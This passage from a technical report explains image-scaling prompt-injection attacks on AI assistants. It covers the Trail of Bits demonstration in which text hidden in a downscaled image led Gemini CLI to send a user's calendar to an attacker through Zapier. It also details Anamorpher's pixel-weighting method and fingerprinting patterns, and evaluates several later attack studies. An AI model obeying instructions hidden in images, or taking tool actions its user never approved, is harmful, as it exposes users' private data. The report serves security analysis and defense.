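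Pan & Scan cuts an image into pieces before shrinking them. If it cut the photo into four pieces of 2000 × 1500 pixels, each piece would shrink to 896 × 896, a ratio of 2.2 across and 1.7 down. These ratios are half those for the whole photo, so an attack image tuned to the whole photo would probably not work on the pieces. An earlier version of Google's *Media resolution* lists Pan & Scan as part of the default setting for Gemini 2.5, at about 2,048 tokens. The Gemini 3 settings on the same page have a fixed token limit instead.

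Google's guides are not fully consistent about how its models now process images. Google's *Image understanding* still describes tiles of 768 × 768 pixels at 258 tokens each. By its rough formula, the 4000 × 3000 photo would need four tiles, or 1,032 tokens, and shrinking a piece 2,000 pixels wide to 768 would give β = 2.6. But Vohra and Xu found that the two Gemini 3 models reported 1,064 tokens for a photo of this shape, in a 38 × 28 grid, and that larger photos did not increase the count. The tile rule therefore seems to describe older models.

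Developers have a good reason to split images into tiles themselves. In Vohra and Xu's tests, sending up to nine tiles with a small overview raised accuracy by 11 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. Tiles cut from the original at full size may not need shrinking, in which case no hidden text appears in them. The overview has usually been downscaled, so it could still contain the text.

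### One photo and its copies

Suppose someone sends the 4000 × 3000 photo from a phone to an assistant that runs on a current Claude model. The photo may exist in five versions:

1. **The original file**, at 4000 × 3000 pixels.
2. **The picture on the screen.** The chat window might draw it 400 pixels wide, with β = 10. The phone or browser makes this copy with its own method, and the 2019 browser test found that the method varied between browsers. The assistant never receives it.
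3. **The app's copy.** To speed up the upload, the app might shrink the photo to 2000 × 1500 and compress it.
4. **The server's copy.** At 2000 × 1500, the picture needs 3,888 tokens. This is within the limit, so the server leaves its size alone.
5. **The model input.** The server adds empty pixels at the right and bottom until each side is a multiple of 28, which makes the picture 2016 × 1512.

If the app had sent the original, the server would have shrunk it to 2212 × 1659 and padded it to 2212 × 1680. An attack prepared for that size would probably fail when the app shrinks the photo first, because the app samples different pixels. Compression also changes pixel values slightly. The attacker has to know every step between the file and the model, but the person who uploads the photo knows no more about those steps than the attacker does.

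An autonomous agent can add further copies of an image. When it visits a web page, the browser may shrink a picture to fit the layout, and the agent's program then takes a screenshot and may shrink that too. Claude's service rejects oversized screenshots that a program returns to its computer-use and browser-use tools instead of resizing them, so the developer's program has to do the downscaling. *Google Adds “Agentic Vision” to Gemini 3 Flash* (Edge AI and Vision Alliance, 2026) describes a Google feature that lets the model write code to crop or enlarge a picture. The results become part of the model's input, so it may work from several versions of one photo.

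### Where a person can look

| Interface | What a person can usually see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Web chat | The original file, and a thumbnail or larger view in the browser | Copies made by the app and server |
| Phone | The photo, scaled to fit the screen | Copies made by the app and server |
| Command line | Often only the file name, unless the person opens the file separately | Every resized copy |
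| Programming interface | Any copy the developer's own program makes | The server's copy, if the server resizes |
| Autonomous agent | Whatever the program records, often after the agent has acted | Usually every copy while the agent works |

The prompt area in Google's cloud console, where developers try out models, shows a thumbnail of an uploaded file and the total token count, according to Google Cloud's *Image understanding*. The token count may indicate roughly how much detail the model receives, but it does not show what the picture contains. Trail of Bits found that the command-line tool it attacked had no preview. It also suggested that phones and other small devices might be more vulnerable, because they more often require a fixed image size and their standard software includes poor downscaling methods.

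Developers who use a programming interface are best able to see what the model receives. With Claude, they can shrink a picture to the permitted size themselves and set an option that makes the server reject any picture it would otherwise resize. They then have the same picture as the model, apart from padding and possible changes of format or orientation. Anthropic does not offer this option for PDF files, whose pages its server turns into images at a size the developer cannot control. A developer who has the resized copy may still show the app's users only the original.

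OWASP publishes a security list called the LLM Top 10. According to *AI 黑魔法（10）* (Vivian, 2026), the 2026 edition's definition of prompt injection covers pictures, audio and video, including input that the system may not show to the user.

Users also can't reliably tell from an assistant's answer that an image has lost detail. Vohra and Xu examined questions that a model got wrong from the whole photo but right from tiles, which suggests that the detail had been lost in the whole photo. In these cases, the two Gemini models gave a wrong answer with high confidence 43% and 48% of the time, compared with 5% and 9% for the two Claude models.

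### Why a thumbnail is no check

A thumbnail is a downscaled copy, so it might seem a good place to look for text that appears during downscaling. But the attacker has tuned the text to one size and one method. Suppose a server shrinks a photo from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels wide with nearest-neighbour scaling. At β = 4, it reads the third pixel in each group of four:

3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, …

The attacker changes only these pixels. The app draws a thumbnail 400 pixels wide, also with nearest-neighbour scaling. At β = 10, it reads the sixth pixel in each group of ten:

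6, 16, 26, 36, 46, 56, …

The server reads only odd-numbered pixels and the thumbnail only even-numbered ones, so the thumbnail shows none of the attacker's changes. A thumbnail 800 pixels wide would instead read pixels 3, 8, 13, 18, 23 and so on. One in four of these is altered, or one in sixteen counting both width and height, so the changes would look like scattered dots instead of letters.

Area scaling would not make the thumbnail a dependable check. It would include the altered pixels, but they make up only a sixteenth of the picture. If the attacker hid solid black in a light grey area of brightness 200, that area would be about 12 levels darker on average in the thumbnail, and thin letters would be fainter still. Capitals 10 pixels tall in the server's copy would also shrink to 4 pixels in the 400-pixel thumbnail.

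Opening the photo at full size does not help much either, because even a careful viewer would probably notice only speckle.

Even a preview of the right size can mislead if it uses a different kernel. Pillow's bilinear method, for example, dilutes altered pixels more than OpenCV's does, so a preview made with Pillow could show a faint smudge where a model whose images are resized with OpenCV receives readable text. To rule out hidden text, a person would have to see the exact model input, after every resizing and compression step. None of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google guides cited here describes a way to retrieve that input from the server.

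## Hidden instructions in images sent to Gemini and other assistants, 2025

In August 2025, Kikimora Morozova and Suha Sabi Hussain of Trail of Bits published image-scaling attacks on AI assistants. In their main demonstration, they stole calendar data through Google's Gemini CLI. The 2019 image-scaling attacks could only make a classifier give a wrong label, but an attacker who hides a written instruction in an image can ask an assistant to do anything it can do.

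### From a photo to a stolen calendar

Gemini CLI is a program that runs in a terminal, a window for typing commands. It can use outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs called MCP servers to offer tools to a model. Trail of Bits connected Gemini CLI to the MCP server of Zapier, a company that links apps together. The server now offers actions in more than 9,000 apps, such as sending emails and updating records.

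The attack took these steps:

1. The user uploads a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, which shows no preview.
2. Software shrinks the image on its way to the model, and the hidden text appears.
3. The model reads the text and treats it as an instruction from the user.
4. The model requests a tool call, giving the name of a Zapier tool and the details the tool needs.
5. Gemini CLI checks whether it has to ask the user. The configuration tells it not to, so it passes the request to Zapier.
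6. Zapier takes data from the user's Google Calendar and sends it to the attacker's email address.

Normally, the user could stop the attack at the fifth step. According to Gemini CLI's guide to MCP servers, the program asks for permission, and the user can allow the call once, always allow that tool, always allow every tool on that server, or cancel. A setting called "trust" skips this request for every tool on a server. Zapier's default configuration for Gemini CLI turned this setting on, and Trail of Bits used that configuration unchanged.

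The theft presumably needed at least two actions, one to read the calendar and one to send the email. Gemini CLI returns the result of each tool call to the model, so the model can copy calendar entries from one call into the next. With trust off, Gemini CLI would have asked the user to approve sending an email, even though the user had asked only about a photo. It would not have asked someone who had earlier chosen to always allow Zapier's server.

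### What the image and the permissions each contributed

| Link in the attack | What supplied it |
|---|---|
| A picture that looks harmless at full size | The image |
| An instruction that appears in the smaller copy | The image, together with downscaling software that it was designed for |
| No view of the smaller copy | Gemini CLI's interface |
| Text in a picture treated as an instruction | The model |
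| Tools that can read a calendar and send email | The Zapier connection and the accounts linked to it |
| No question before the tools run | The trust setting in Zapier's default configuration |

The image supplied the instruction and hid it from the user, but the model's access to the calendar came from the Zapier connection. Without that connection, the same image might still have changed the model's answer or led it to misuse Gemini CLI's built-in tools.

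The permissions were dangerous even without the image, because an attacker could also have tried to trigger the theft with text hidden in a web page or document that Gemini CLI was reading. An attack image is harder to detect. Careful users can read a suspicious document before giving it to an assistant, but they would not see the instruction if they opened the photo.

The user might not have to choose the image. MCP tools can return images as well as text, and Gemini CLI passes both to the model. A tool that fetches an email attachment, for example, could therefore return an attack image, and the hidden text would appear if software then shrank the image in the right way. Trail of Bits did not demonstrate this route. In its demonstration, the user uploaded the file.

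### Five other systems

Trail of Bits also reported successful image-scaling attacks on five other systems:

| System | What it is | What Trail of Bits reports about the display |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI Studio, with a Gemini model | Google's cloud console for trying out models | It showed the full-size image while the model received the downscaled one |
| Genspark | An AI agent from another company | What the user saw differed from the model input |
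| Gemini's web interface | Google's chat website | No description |
| Gemini's programming interface, through the program llm | A command-line program for querying models | No description |
| Google Assistant on an Android phone | Google's phone assistant | No description |

Trail of Bits considered the attack particularly effective on Vertex AI Studio because the interface displays a picture that the user may reasonably take for the one the model receives. A person using Gemini CLI at least knows that there is no preview.

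The amount of harm the attacks did on these five systems is less clear. In its post, Trail of Bits describes data theft step by step only for Gemini CLI. In its September newsletter, Trail of Bits (2025) also listed Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark among the systems from which it had taken data. It claimed unauthorised tool calls on these systems as well in the abstract of a later conference talk. Neither text explains which tools the models used or what permissions they had, so outsiders can follow how hidden text led to stolen data only in the Gemini CLI case.

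Trail of Bits also wrote that the weakness extends far beyond the systems it named. This is plausible because many services shrink large images, but the post includes no list or count to support it.

### How often the attack works

The post doesn't report success rates, which versions of Gemini the team attacked, how many images it tried or how many attempts failed. The demonstrations therefore show that the attack is possible, but not how reliable it is.

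Even when the hidden text appears as planned, the attack succeeds only if the model reads it, follows it and makes a correct tool call. As a hypothetical example, if the model read the text in 90% of attempts, followed it in half of those and made the correct call in 80% of the attempts where it followed the text, the attack success rate would be 36% (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). Later tests on web agents by Zhao and colleagues showed that the gap between noticing hidden instructions and following them can be large.

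In *Anamorpher*, the guide to the software it released for making attack images, Trail of Bits warns that results vary and recommends running each example five times. Five runs are enough to show that an image can work, but too few to measure how often. An attack that works 60% of the time would succeed in all five runs about 8% of the time, and one that works 20% of the time would fail in all five about a third of the time.

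A low success rate would still be useful to some attackers. If an attacker posts an image that thousands of people may pass to an assistant, only a few of those assistants need to follow the instruction. An attacker with one particular victim may get only one attempt.

### Identifying the downscaling method

Trail of Bits first had to find out how each service shrank its images. The 2019 researchers had needed up to 150 probes to do this, each testing guesses about the settings. Trail of Bits instead used pictures with fine patterns, because each downscaling method distorts them in its own way.

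The test set included checkerboards, concentric circles, vertical and horizontal bands, slanted edges and moiré patterns (the broad ripples that appear when two fine grids overlap). The team looked for blurring, aliasing, inconsistent colours, unusual treatment of the picture's borders, and ringing (a light or dark line beside an edge).

A small calculation shows why such patterns are useful. Suppose a service shrinks a picture with β = 4. One test picture is a checkerboard whose squares are single black and white pixels. Another has an edge between a light area of brightness 200 and a dark area of brightness 50, and one new pixel replaces three light pixels and one dark one: 200, 200, 200, 50. With the basic versions of the four methods described earlier, the results are:

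| Method | Checkerboard | New pixel at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | All black or all white | 200 |
| Bilinear | Mid-grey | 200 |
| Bicubic | Mid-grey | 209 |
| Area scaling | Mid-grey | About 163 |

Nearest-neighbour gives a solid colour because every fourth pixel of the checkerboard has the same colour. Bicubic scaling gives the dark pixel a negative weight, which makes the pixel at the edge brighter than any in the original, an effect called ringing. The two tests together can distinguish all four methods, but neither can alone. A slanted edge is more useful than a vertical one because it crosses the sampling points at many distances, so one image shows how the method behaves at all of them.

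Bands can also reveal the scaling ratio. In the earlier example of aliasing, stripes that repeated every five pixels became false stripes five pixels apart in the smaller image at β = 4. At β = 4.5, they would be ten pixels apart. If the software uses strong antialiasing, the stripes fade to an even grey. Testing vertical and horizontal bands separately shows whether the service shrinks the width and height by the same factor.

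The attacker needs to identify the software library as well as the scaling method, because libraries implement the same method differently. Some libraries have also had different bugs, which can help an attacker tell them apart. Trail of Bits wrote that its patterns typically revealed enough to choose one of its prepared attacks.

The Trail of Bits post does not explain how the team saw the distortions on services that return only text. A tester could ask the assistant to describe the picture, which would give more information than a classifier's label, but the description may not reflect a difference as small as that between 200 and 209. This may be one reason the team used patterns whose distortions spread over the whole picture. Trail of Bits listed better fingerprinting as a topic for future work.

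A fingerprint can also become outdated. According to Trail of Bits, production systems may change how they scale images, so its attack images may not work on the same services today.

### How Anamorpher hides text in dark areas

The team released Anamorpher, an open-source tool for making attack images. The tool is named after anamorphosis, an old technique for painting a distorted picture that looks right only from a certain angle or in a curved mirror. Anamorpher can make images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, and users can compare the results across four libraries or add their own downscaling method.

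Trail of Bits explained the principle using OpenCV's bicubic method, which gives some pixels more weight than others when it shrinks a picture. The attacker starts with a picture that has large dark areas. In these areas, the attacker's software brightens the pixels with the most weight, so the background turns red when the picture shrinks. It leaves the areas that will form the letters mostly unaltered, so the smaller copy shows black writing on red.

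Take a dark block of 4 × 4 pixels in which the red, green and blue values are all 20. Suppose it shrinks to one pixel with the bicubic weights given earlier. The attacker wants the new pixel to have a red value of 180. The solution with the smallest sum of squared changes is:

| Pixels in the block | Original red value | Altered red value |
|---|---|---|
| Four in the centre | 20 | About 143 |
| Eight along the sides | 20 | About 6 |
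| Four in the corners | 20 | About 22 |

The pixels along the sides become darker because their weights are negative, so lowering their values raises the result slightly. The average red value of the block is now only about 44. A person too far away to distinguish the pixels would see roughly that average next to letters that still have a value of 20, a difference of about 24 levels, compared with 160 in the model input.

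Trail of Bits did not explain why it chose red. One advantage may be that a common formula for brightness gives red a weight of only about 30%, so an average increase of 24 levels in red adds about 7 levels of brightness.

Area scaling would weaken this attack considerably, because the new pixel would have a red value of 44 instead of 180. The attack works best on bicubic scaling and also on some versions of bilinear scaling. According to Trail of Bits, not every image works against every version of these scaling methods.

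The changes can be seen when the picture is enlarged. AI Tinkerers' *Anamorpher*, the announcement of a live demonstration by one of the tool's two developers, describes a plan to zoom in and point out the altered pixels. The team did not report testing whether people notice the changes at normal size. Someone who enlarges a dark area might see a regular grid of reddish dots, but few people inspect a photo this way before asking an assistant about it.

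### Why text is easier to hide than a whole picture

The 2019 program had to control every pixel of the output image, including the background around the wolf. Anamorpher's bicubic method alters only the dark areas, and the rest of the small copy can still show the original photo.

The letters change the picture very little in those areas because it is already dark there. This avoids the dark dots that earlier attacks left when they hid black content in a light picture. With Anamorpher, the attacker chooses the colours of the message to suit the photo, but the photo must have a dark area large enough for the message, so a snowy landscape would be a poor choice.

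Small errors also matter less, because a patchy red background is acceptable if the model can still read the letters. Anamorpher uses least-squares optimisation instead of the 2019 program's strict tolerance. This method minimises the total squared error and can return a close approximation when an exact match is impossible.

The software changes the background around the letters, so the altered area is larger than the letters alone. This might make the message somewhat easier to detect than the single line of text considered earlier, but Trail of Bits did not report testing any detector.

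In the smaller copy, the message is conspicuous, because it appears as a red patch with writing on it.

### A product flaw or a trust setting

Whether the Gemini CLI theft is a flaw in Google's product depends partly on who is responsible for the trust setting. According to Gemini CLI's guide, the setting is off by default and users should turn it on only for servers they completely control. The demonstration went against this advice by turning it on for a server that Zapier controls. One could therefore argue that Trail of Bits showed what happens when someone removes a safeguard, and that a malicious document could have caused the same damage.

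This argument is weak because the user may never have chosen the setting. It came with Zapier's default configuration, so people could lose the confirmation questions by following the normal setup. Other published examples also made the setting look routine. One sample configuration in Gemini CLI's own guide has trust switched on. GitHub's instructions for connecting its server to Gemini CLI did too, until LuluBeatson (2025), a contributor to that project, proposed removing the line in October. LuluBeatson wanted to simplify the example and did not mention security.

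Even users who deliberately turned trust on may not have understood what they were accepting. They let Gemini CLI use Zapier without asking, probably with their own requests in mind. They could not have considered the hidden instruction because the program never showed it to them.

Trail of Bits noted that researchers had already used prompt injection to steal data or run code through other coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Some attacks changed an agent's configuration to avoid confirmation questions, and others exploited overly broad lists of permitted websites. Trail of Bits concluded that such tools still lacked sufficiently secure defaults. It argued that text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit approval.

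The calendar theft is better evidence against Zapier's default configuration than against Gemini CLI, since Google's own default would have asked the user for confirmation. But the trust setting doesn't explain why users did not see the hidden text. Vertex AI Studio showed users one image and gave the model a different one, regardless of what users chose. This mismatch is strong evidence of a product flaw, even where the model has no tools and the worst result is a false answer.

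### Google's position and later changes

Trail of Bits lists the research among its disclosures and names Google Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark in the entry. The post includes no reply from the companies. Google's guide treats the trust setting as the user's responsibility, and Google has also commented on related attacks.

A month before the post appeared, Google had fixed a different weakness in Gemini CLI. The security company Tracebit had found that the program could send out a user's data by running commands that it didn't show in its output. According to SC Media, Tracebit reported this on June 27, 2025, and Google released a corrected version on July 25. Google said its security model for the program relied on sandboxing, which restricts what software can do on the user's computer, but Tracebit pointed out that Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default.

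A sandbox would probably not have prevented the calendar theft. Zapier's server reads the calendar and sends the email from outside the user's computer, and Gemini CLI needs permission to contact that server for the connection to work. The image-scaling attack is also harder to fix than the bug Tracebit found, because it can succeed even when the resizing software, the model and Zapier's tools all work as designed.

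Google has since described indirect prompt injection as a continuing problem. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team for generative AI, called it "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Gavish was writing about Gemini in Google's office apps and about injections in general.

The software in the demonstration has also changed. A 2026 version of Zapier's setup guide for Gemini CLI gives a command that does not turn trust on, so Gemini CLI should ask before it uses Zapier's tools. The guide does not explain why this differs from the 2025 configuration. By October 23, 2026, Zapier had rewritten the page for Antigravity, Google's newer platform for AI agents.

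Google announced the move from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI in May 2026. According to Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026), Gemini CLI would stop working on June 18 for free users and subscribers to Google's consumer plans. Organisations with a business licence and customers with paid access keys could keep using it. Google said it needed a single product in which several agents can work together, and did not present the change as a security measure.

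None of these changes alters how Google's servers shrink an image. Zapier's new command restores a confirmation prompt before data can be stolen, but the model may still receive text that the user has not seen.

### What the Black Hat Europe talk added

Later in 2025, Trail of Bits presented the research at Black Hat Europe, a security conference. The talk covered the attacks on Google's products and Genspark, fingerprinting with test patterns, and a demonstration of Anamorpher. It also extended the argument from downscaling to other ways software changes a file before a model receives it.

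One of these is dithering, which imitates shades that an image format cannot store. With only black and white pixels, for example, software can represent mid-grey by making half of the pixels black in a fine pattern. The software places the black pixels according to a fixed rule, so an attacker who knows the rule might be able to make them form letters. The talk also named changes to audio as a possible way to introduce hidden instructions.

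The talk proposed two defenses, showing users the processed image and designing assistants so that injected text can do less. Its example of the second was the action selector pattern, in which a model can only choose from a fixed set of actions. This restriction would limit the damage from any injected instruction, including one that reaches the model without downscaling.

In the August post, Trail of Bits listed further ideas for attackers to explore. One was to convey an instruction through pictures instead of words. Another was factorized diffusion, in which an image generator makes a picture that shows different content when viewed differently, such as from farther away. The generator can build the hidden content into the shapes and shading of a new image, whereas Anamorpher alters the pixels of an existing photo.

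## Images made by feedback search and by generative models, 2025 and 2026

Researchers had already used an image generator this way when Trail of Bits suggested it. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) presented *Resolution Attack* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They made pictures that show one subject at full size and another when small, such as a guitar that becomes a dog. Later teams tried to hide instructions rather than a second subject. One used a model's replies to guide its search, and another retrained an image generator.

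### A guitar that shrinks to a dog

Yu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text description, until a picture remains. The team gave it two descriptions, one of the guitar and one of the dog. At most steps, the model estimates the noise once for each description, and the program combines the two estimates:

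**ε = f_L(ε_L) + f_H(ε_H)**

Here ε_L is the estimate for the dog and ε_H is the estimate for the guitar. The filter f_L keeps only the long waves, which form the coarse layout, and f_H keeps the short ones, which form the fine detail. Diffusion models form the layout before the detail, so the first 20 of the 300 steps use only the dog's description and the last 20 use only the guitar's.

The team made 1,000 images of 512 × 512 pixels, each meant to show one of ten subjects at full size and a dog when shrunk to 64 × 64. An attack succeeded if a classifier gave the intended answer at both sizes. The success rate ranged from 43.6% to 71.4% across five classifiers. LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, named both subjects correctly in 63.6% of cases. With 768 × 768 images, the classifiers' rates rose to between 68.9% and 81.4%, probably because a larger image has more room for detail that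 disappears when it is shrunk.

Ordinary preprocessing did not reveal the dog. ResNet-50 takes 224 × 224 pixel images, and it still identified the full-size subject in 68.5% of the 512-pixel files. The attack works only if another program shrinks the picture much further first. Yu and colleagues also wanted to deceive people, but they reported no test with human viewers.

### Searching with a model's replies

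*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) alters an existing photo, so it needs no image generator. The program adds noise to the photo, sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash and uses the reply to choose the next change. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the model.

The program gives each version of the image a score:

**R = w₁ · s − w₂ · d − w₃ · (1 − c)**

Here s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, d measures the visible difference from the original photo, and c is the model's confidence in its answer. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts, with success counting most. Zeeshan and Satti compared two ways of searching for a high score. Hill climbing changes the noise slightly and keeps the change only if the score rises. A genetic algorithm keeps a collection of noise patterns, blends pairs of them and adds random changes. Both searches stop when an attack succeeds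 or they reach their maximum number of rounds.

| | Hill climbing | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 87 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| Average rounds until success | 23.4 | 31.7 |
| Requests to the model per trial | 12.5 | 15.8 |
| Average time until success | 127 seconds | 190 seconds |
| Average visible difference, from 0 to 1 | 0.085 | 0.069 |

The gap between 87 and 91 successes is small enough to be due to chance. Both rates are high, but there are good reasons to doubt that they measure hidden instructions.

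One reason is how success was defined. Zeeshan and Satti also report a "decision manipulation rate", which counts unintended classifications or responses, and it equals the attack success rate for both methods. A trial may therefore have counted as a success even if the noise only confused the model. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) criticise this practice in research on adversarial noise. They argue that published success rates of 60% to 80% mix cases where the output changed with cases where the model produced what the attacker wanted.

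The score also does little to guide the search toward text. While every attempt fails, s stays at 0, so the score improves only if the noise becomes less visible or the model's confidence rises, and neither brings the picture closer to a legible sentence. A photo of 4368 × 4368 pixels, the example size in the paper, has about 57 million colour values. Random changes to them seem unlikely to spell out an instruction within a few dozen rounds.

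Zeeshan and Satti also did not report sending the same images without downscaling. If the noise misled Gemini at full size too, the attack would not depend on image scaling. Success rates were 86% to 92% across nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. Zeeshan and Satti take this as a sign that the attack works on many preprocessing systems, but similar rates would also be expected if the noise alone disturbed the model.

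Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Each round needs at least one reply from the model, yet the average number of requests is about half the average number of rounds. At the reported 26 seconds per request, 12.5 requests would take over five minutes, not the reported 127 seconds. The success rate in the abstract, 84.5%, is lower than either result in the tables. The abstract also includes a 32.1% success rate for non-adaptive attacks and a reported drop of more than 45% in accuracy on multi-step tasks, but neither figure appears in the paper's results.

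The paper calls the changes imperceptible, but an average difference of 0.085 corresponds to about 22 brightness levels per pixel, or a PSNR of roughly 21 dB. Quiring and colleagues required 25 dB for a strong match. The test used one model and only 20 images, so the 100 trials per method must have reused images.

Chameleon is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can create hidden text by trial and error. Adjusting an attack image based on a model's replies is still a reasonable idea, and the next study used replies in a way that is easier to check.

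### Training a generator to hide words

People were hiding words in generated pictures before anyone studied them as image-scaling attacks. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) reprints a well-known drawing of a crowd whose clothes form the word "OBEY"; the word becomes clearer from a distance. Such pictures often come from a diffusion model with a ControlNet, an added network that makes the generator follow a given layout. If the layout is a black word on white and the prompt describes a forest, the generator arranges light and dark trees along the letters.

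Zhao and colleagues trained a generator of this kind for their study of what they call scale-induced semantic shift, or SISS. The training repeats four steps:

1. **Generate.** The program makes 5,000 images of 512 × 512 pixels, each combining a short hidden instruction with a busy scene, such as folded clothes or a basket of coffee beans.
2. **Check at two sizes.** It shows each image to the open model Qwen2.5-VL at full size and again after shrinking it to 64 × 64.
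3. **Select.** It keeps an image only if the model finds the hidden text in the small copy but not in the original.
4. **Retrain.** It trains part of the ControlNet on the selected images, then starts again with the improved generator.

The share of images that passed the check rose from 29.5% in the first batch to 56.0% and then 65.4%. Zhao and colleagues retrained only the ControlNet's early layers, which mostly affect local strokes and texture. They also added noise to the selected images, because otherwise the generator tended to put the text in smooth areas where it was easy to see. After 1,000 training steps, the full method succeeded in 52.3% of cases, compared with 45.0% without the noise and 40.0% when all the layers were retrained.

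Earlier rounds had improved the attack, but a fourth lowered its success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 57.7% to 38.7%, perhaps because the generator had become too specialised in the images Qwen2.5-VL had selected.

### What counts as success

For the final test, Zhao and colleagues combined 30 hidden instructions with ten scenes to make 300 images, and did not change them after seeing the target models' answers. They asked each model to describe the picture and any text in it. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, then compared the answer with the hidden instruction without seeing the picture. If b₅₁₂ and b₆₄ record whether the model found the text at each size, an attack succeeds when

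**b₅₁₂ = 0 and b₆₄ = 1.**

The test requires that the model fail to read the instruction in the unscaled image, a control that Chameleon lacked. But it measures whether models read the instruction, not whether they obey it, and the question invited them to look for text. The test also counts an image as a failure if the model reads the instruction at both sizes, though that image could still serve an attacker if the user overlooks the text. Zhao and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people cannot see the text.

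| Model | Best comparison method, 512 to 64 pixels | SISS, 512 to 64 pixels | SISS, 512 to 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.33% | 60.33% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.33% | 57.67% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 47.67% | 62.67% | 17.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.00% | 54.33% | 7.0% |
| Average | 41.08% | 58.75% | 17.68% |

The comparison method is QR-Monster, an existing ControlNet of the kind that SISS retrains. QR-Monster ran at a higher control strength, which makes the generator follow the hidden layout more closely and can also make the words easier to read at full size. The difference of about 18 percentage points may therefore not come entirely from the retraining.

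Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ControlTrace*, measured the effect of control strength with the same family of generators. They hid four-letter words and had the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B read them, either directly or after shrinking the picture to 40 pixels:

| Control strength | Read in the original image | Read after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 68.8% |
| 2.0 | 6.9% | 82.9% |

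These results confirm on a separate set of 3,000 images that shrinking can make hidden words readable. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with anagrams, accuracy on the shrunken pictures fell by 34.8 percentage points. The model apparently recognises familiar words partly by guessing, which suggests that an unfamiliar string, such as the attacker's email address, would be harder to recover than a common verb. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that their models recovered instructions in plain words more reliably than ones containing formatting symbols.

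### The attack needs a very small picture

The average SISS success rate fell at larger output sizes, to 6.85% at 224 × 224 pixels and 5.60% at 336 × 336. No model exceeded 10.7% at either size. Zhao and colleagues describe the 64-pixel case as a stress test and do not assume that deployed models shrink pictures that much.

None of the published limits discussed earlier shrinks an image to 64 pixels. The smallest output for the 4000 × 3000 photo was 512 × 384 pixels, with GPT-6 Astra's "low" setting, and that setting would leave a SISS image at its original size. A picture might still shrink to 64 pixels if a web page displays it as an icon or an app makes a tiny preview for the model. At that size, a line would fit only about ten letters six pixels wide, which leaves little room for a message.

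An attacker also cannot solve the problem by enlarging a SISS image to 4096 × 4096 pixels, because software that shrank it to 512 would roughly restore the picture in which the models had failed to find the text. The final size matters more for these generated images than the scaling ratio, which largely determines how well an attacker can hide content in a classical attack image. An attacker targeting a service that shrinks pictures to 512 pixels would have to generate a much larger scene whose texture disappears at that size while the letters remain. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

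### From reading to acting

Zhao and colleagues also put their images on a web page and gave two AI agents a task there. The page had ordinary form fields and buttons, and ten elements representing the attacker's goals. The researchers recorded whether an agent wrote out the hidden instruction and whether it took an action that served the attacker, such as using one of those ten elements.

| | Gemini-3-Flash, comparison images | Gemini-3-Flash, SISS | GPT-4o, comparison images | GPT-4o, SISS |
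|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the instruction | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
| Acted for the attacker | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |
| Did both | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.00% | 3.67% |

The increase in noticing is large, but the increase in harmful actions could be due to chance. If each column covers the 300 test cases, Gemini-3-Flash acted for the attacker 12 times instead of 7, and GPT-4o 11 times instead of 5.

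With SISS images, every agent that acted for the attacker also wrote out the hidden text, since the share that did both equals the share that acted. This is consistent with the text having influenced them, but they might have clicked on some of the same elements anyway, because their task was to use the page's controls.

The experiment made the hidden text easier to notice than it would be in ordinary use, because the task told the agents to look for it in the picture and identify it. The page also displayed the picture at its full 512 × 512 pixels, so the experiment did not include the strong downscaling on which the main result depends. It mainly measures what agents do with faint text they have been asked to find, and even then they rarely acted on it.

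### Coarse structure instead of sampled pixels

Classical attack images and SISS images both show new content when downscaled, but for nearly opposite reasons. A classical image relies on aliasing, and its hidden content is in the few pixels that the downscaling method samples. In a SISS image, the hidden text appears to lie in the average brightness of large areas. Fine texture distracts from the text at full size, and downscaling averages the texture away.

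Suppose a letter is darker than its surroundings, with an average brightness of 140 against 180. A random texture makes each pixel 60 levels lighter or darker than its local average. Pixels in the letter then have values of 80 or 200, and pixels around it have values of 120 or 240. Many pixels in the letter are lighter than their neighbours outside it, so the outline is hard to follow. Averaging β² such pixels leaves the difference of 40 levels between letter and surroundings intact but reduces the typical variation from 60 levels to 60/β:

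| Size after shrinking from 512 pixels | β | Texture left in the example | Contrast of the letter | Average SISS success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | 1.5 | About 39 levels | 40 levels | 5.60% |
| 224 | 2.3 | About 26 levels | 40 levels | 6.85% |
| 128 | 4 | 15 levels | 40 levels | 17.68% |
| 64 | 8 | 7.5 levels | 40 levels | 58.75% |

The success rates come from the experiment and the other figures from the simplified example. In a real scene, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the texture fades more slowly. This may be why the measured attack needed such strong downscaling.

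Area scaling takes a plain average of the pixels in each block, so it brings out a letter of this kind. In the example, nearest-neighbour scaling would keep one pixel from each block and leave the texture at its full 60 levels. With a classical image, nearest-neighbour scaling reveals the hidden content, while area scaling leaves only a faint trace. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, applying area scaling first lowered the SISS success rate only from 68% to 67%.

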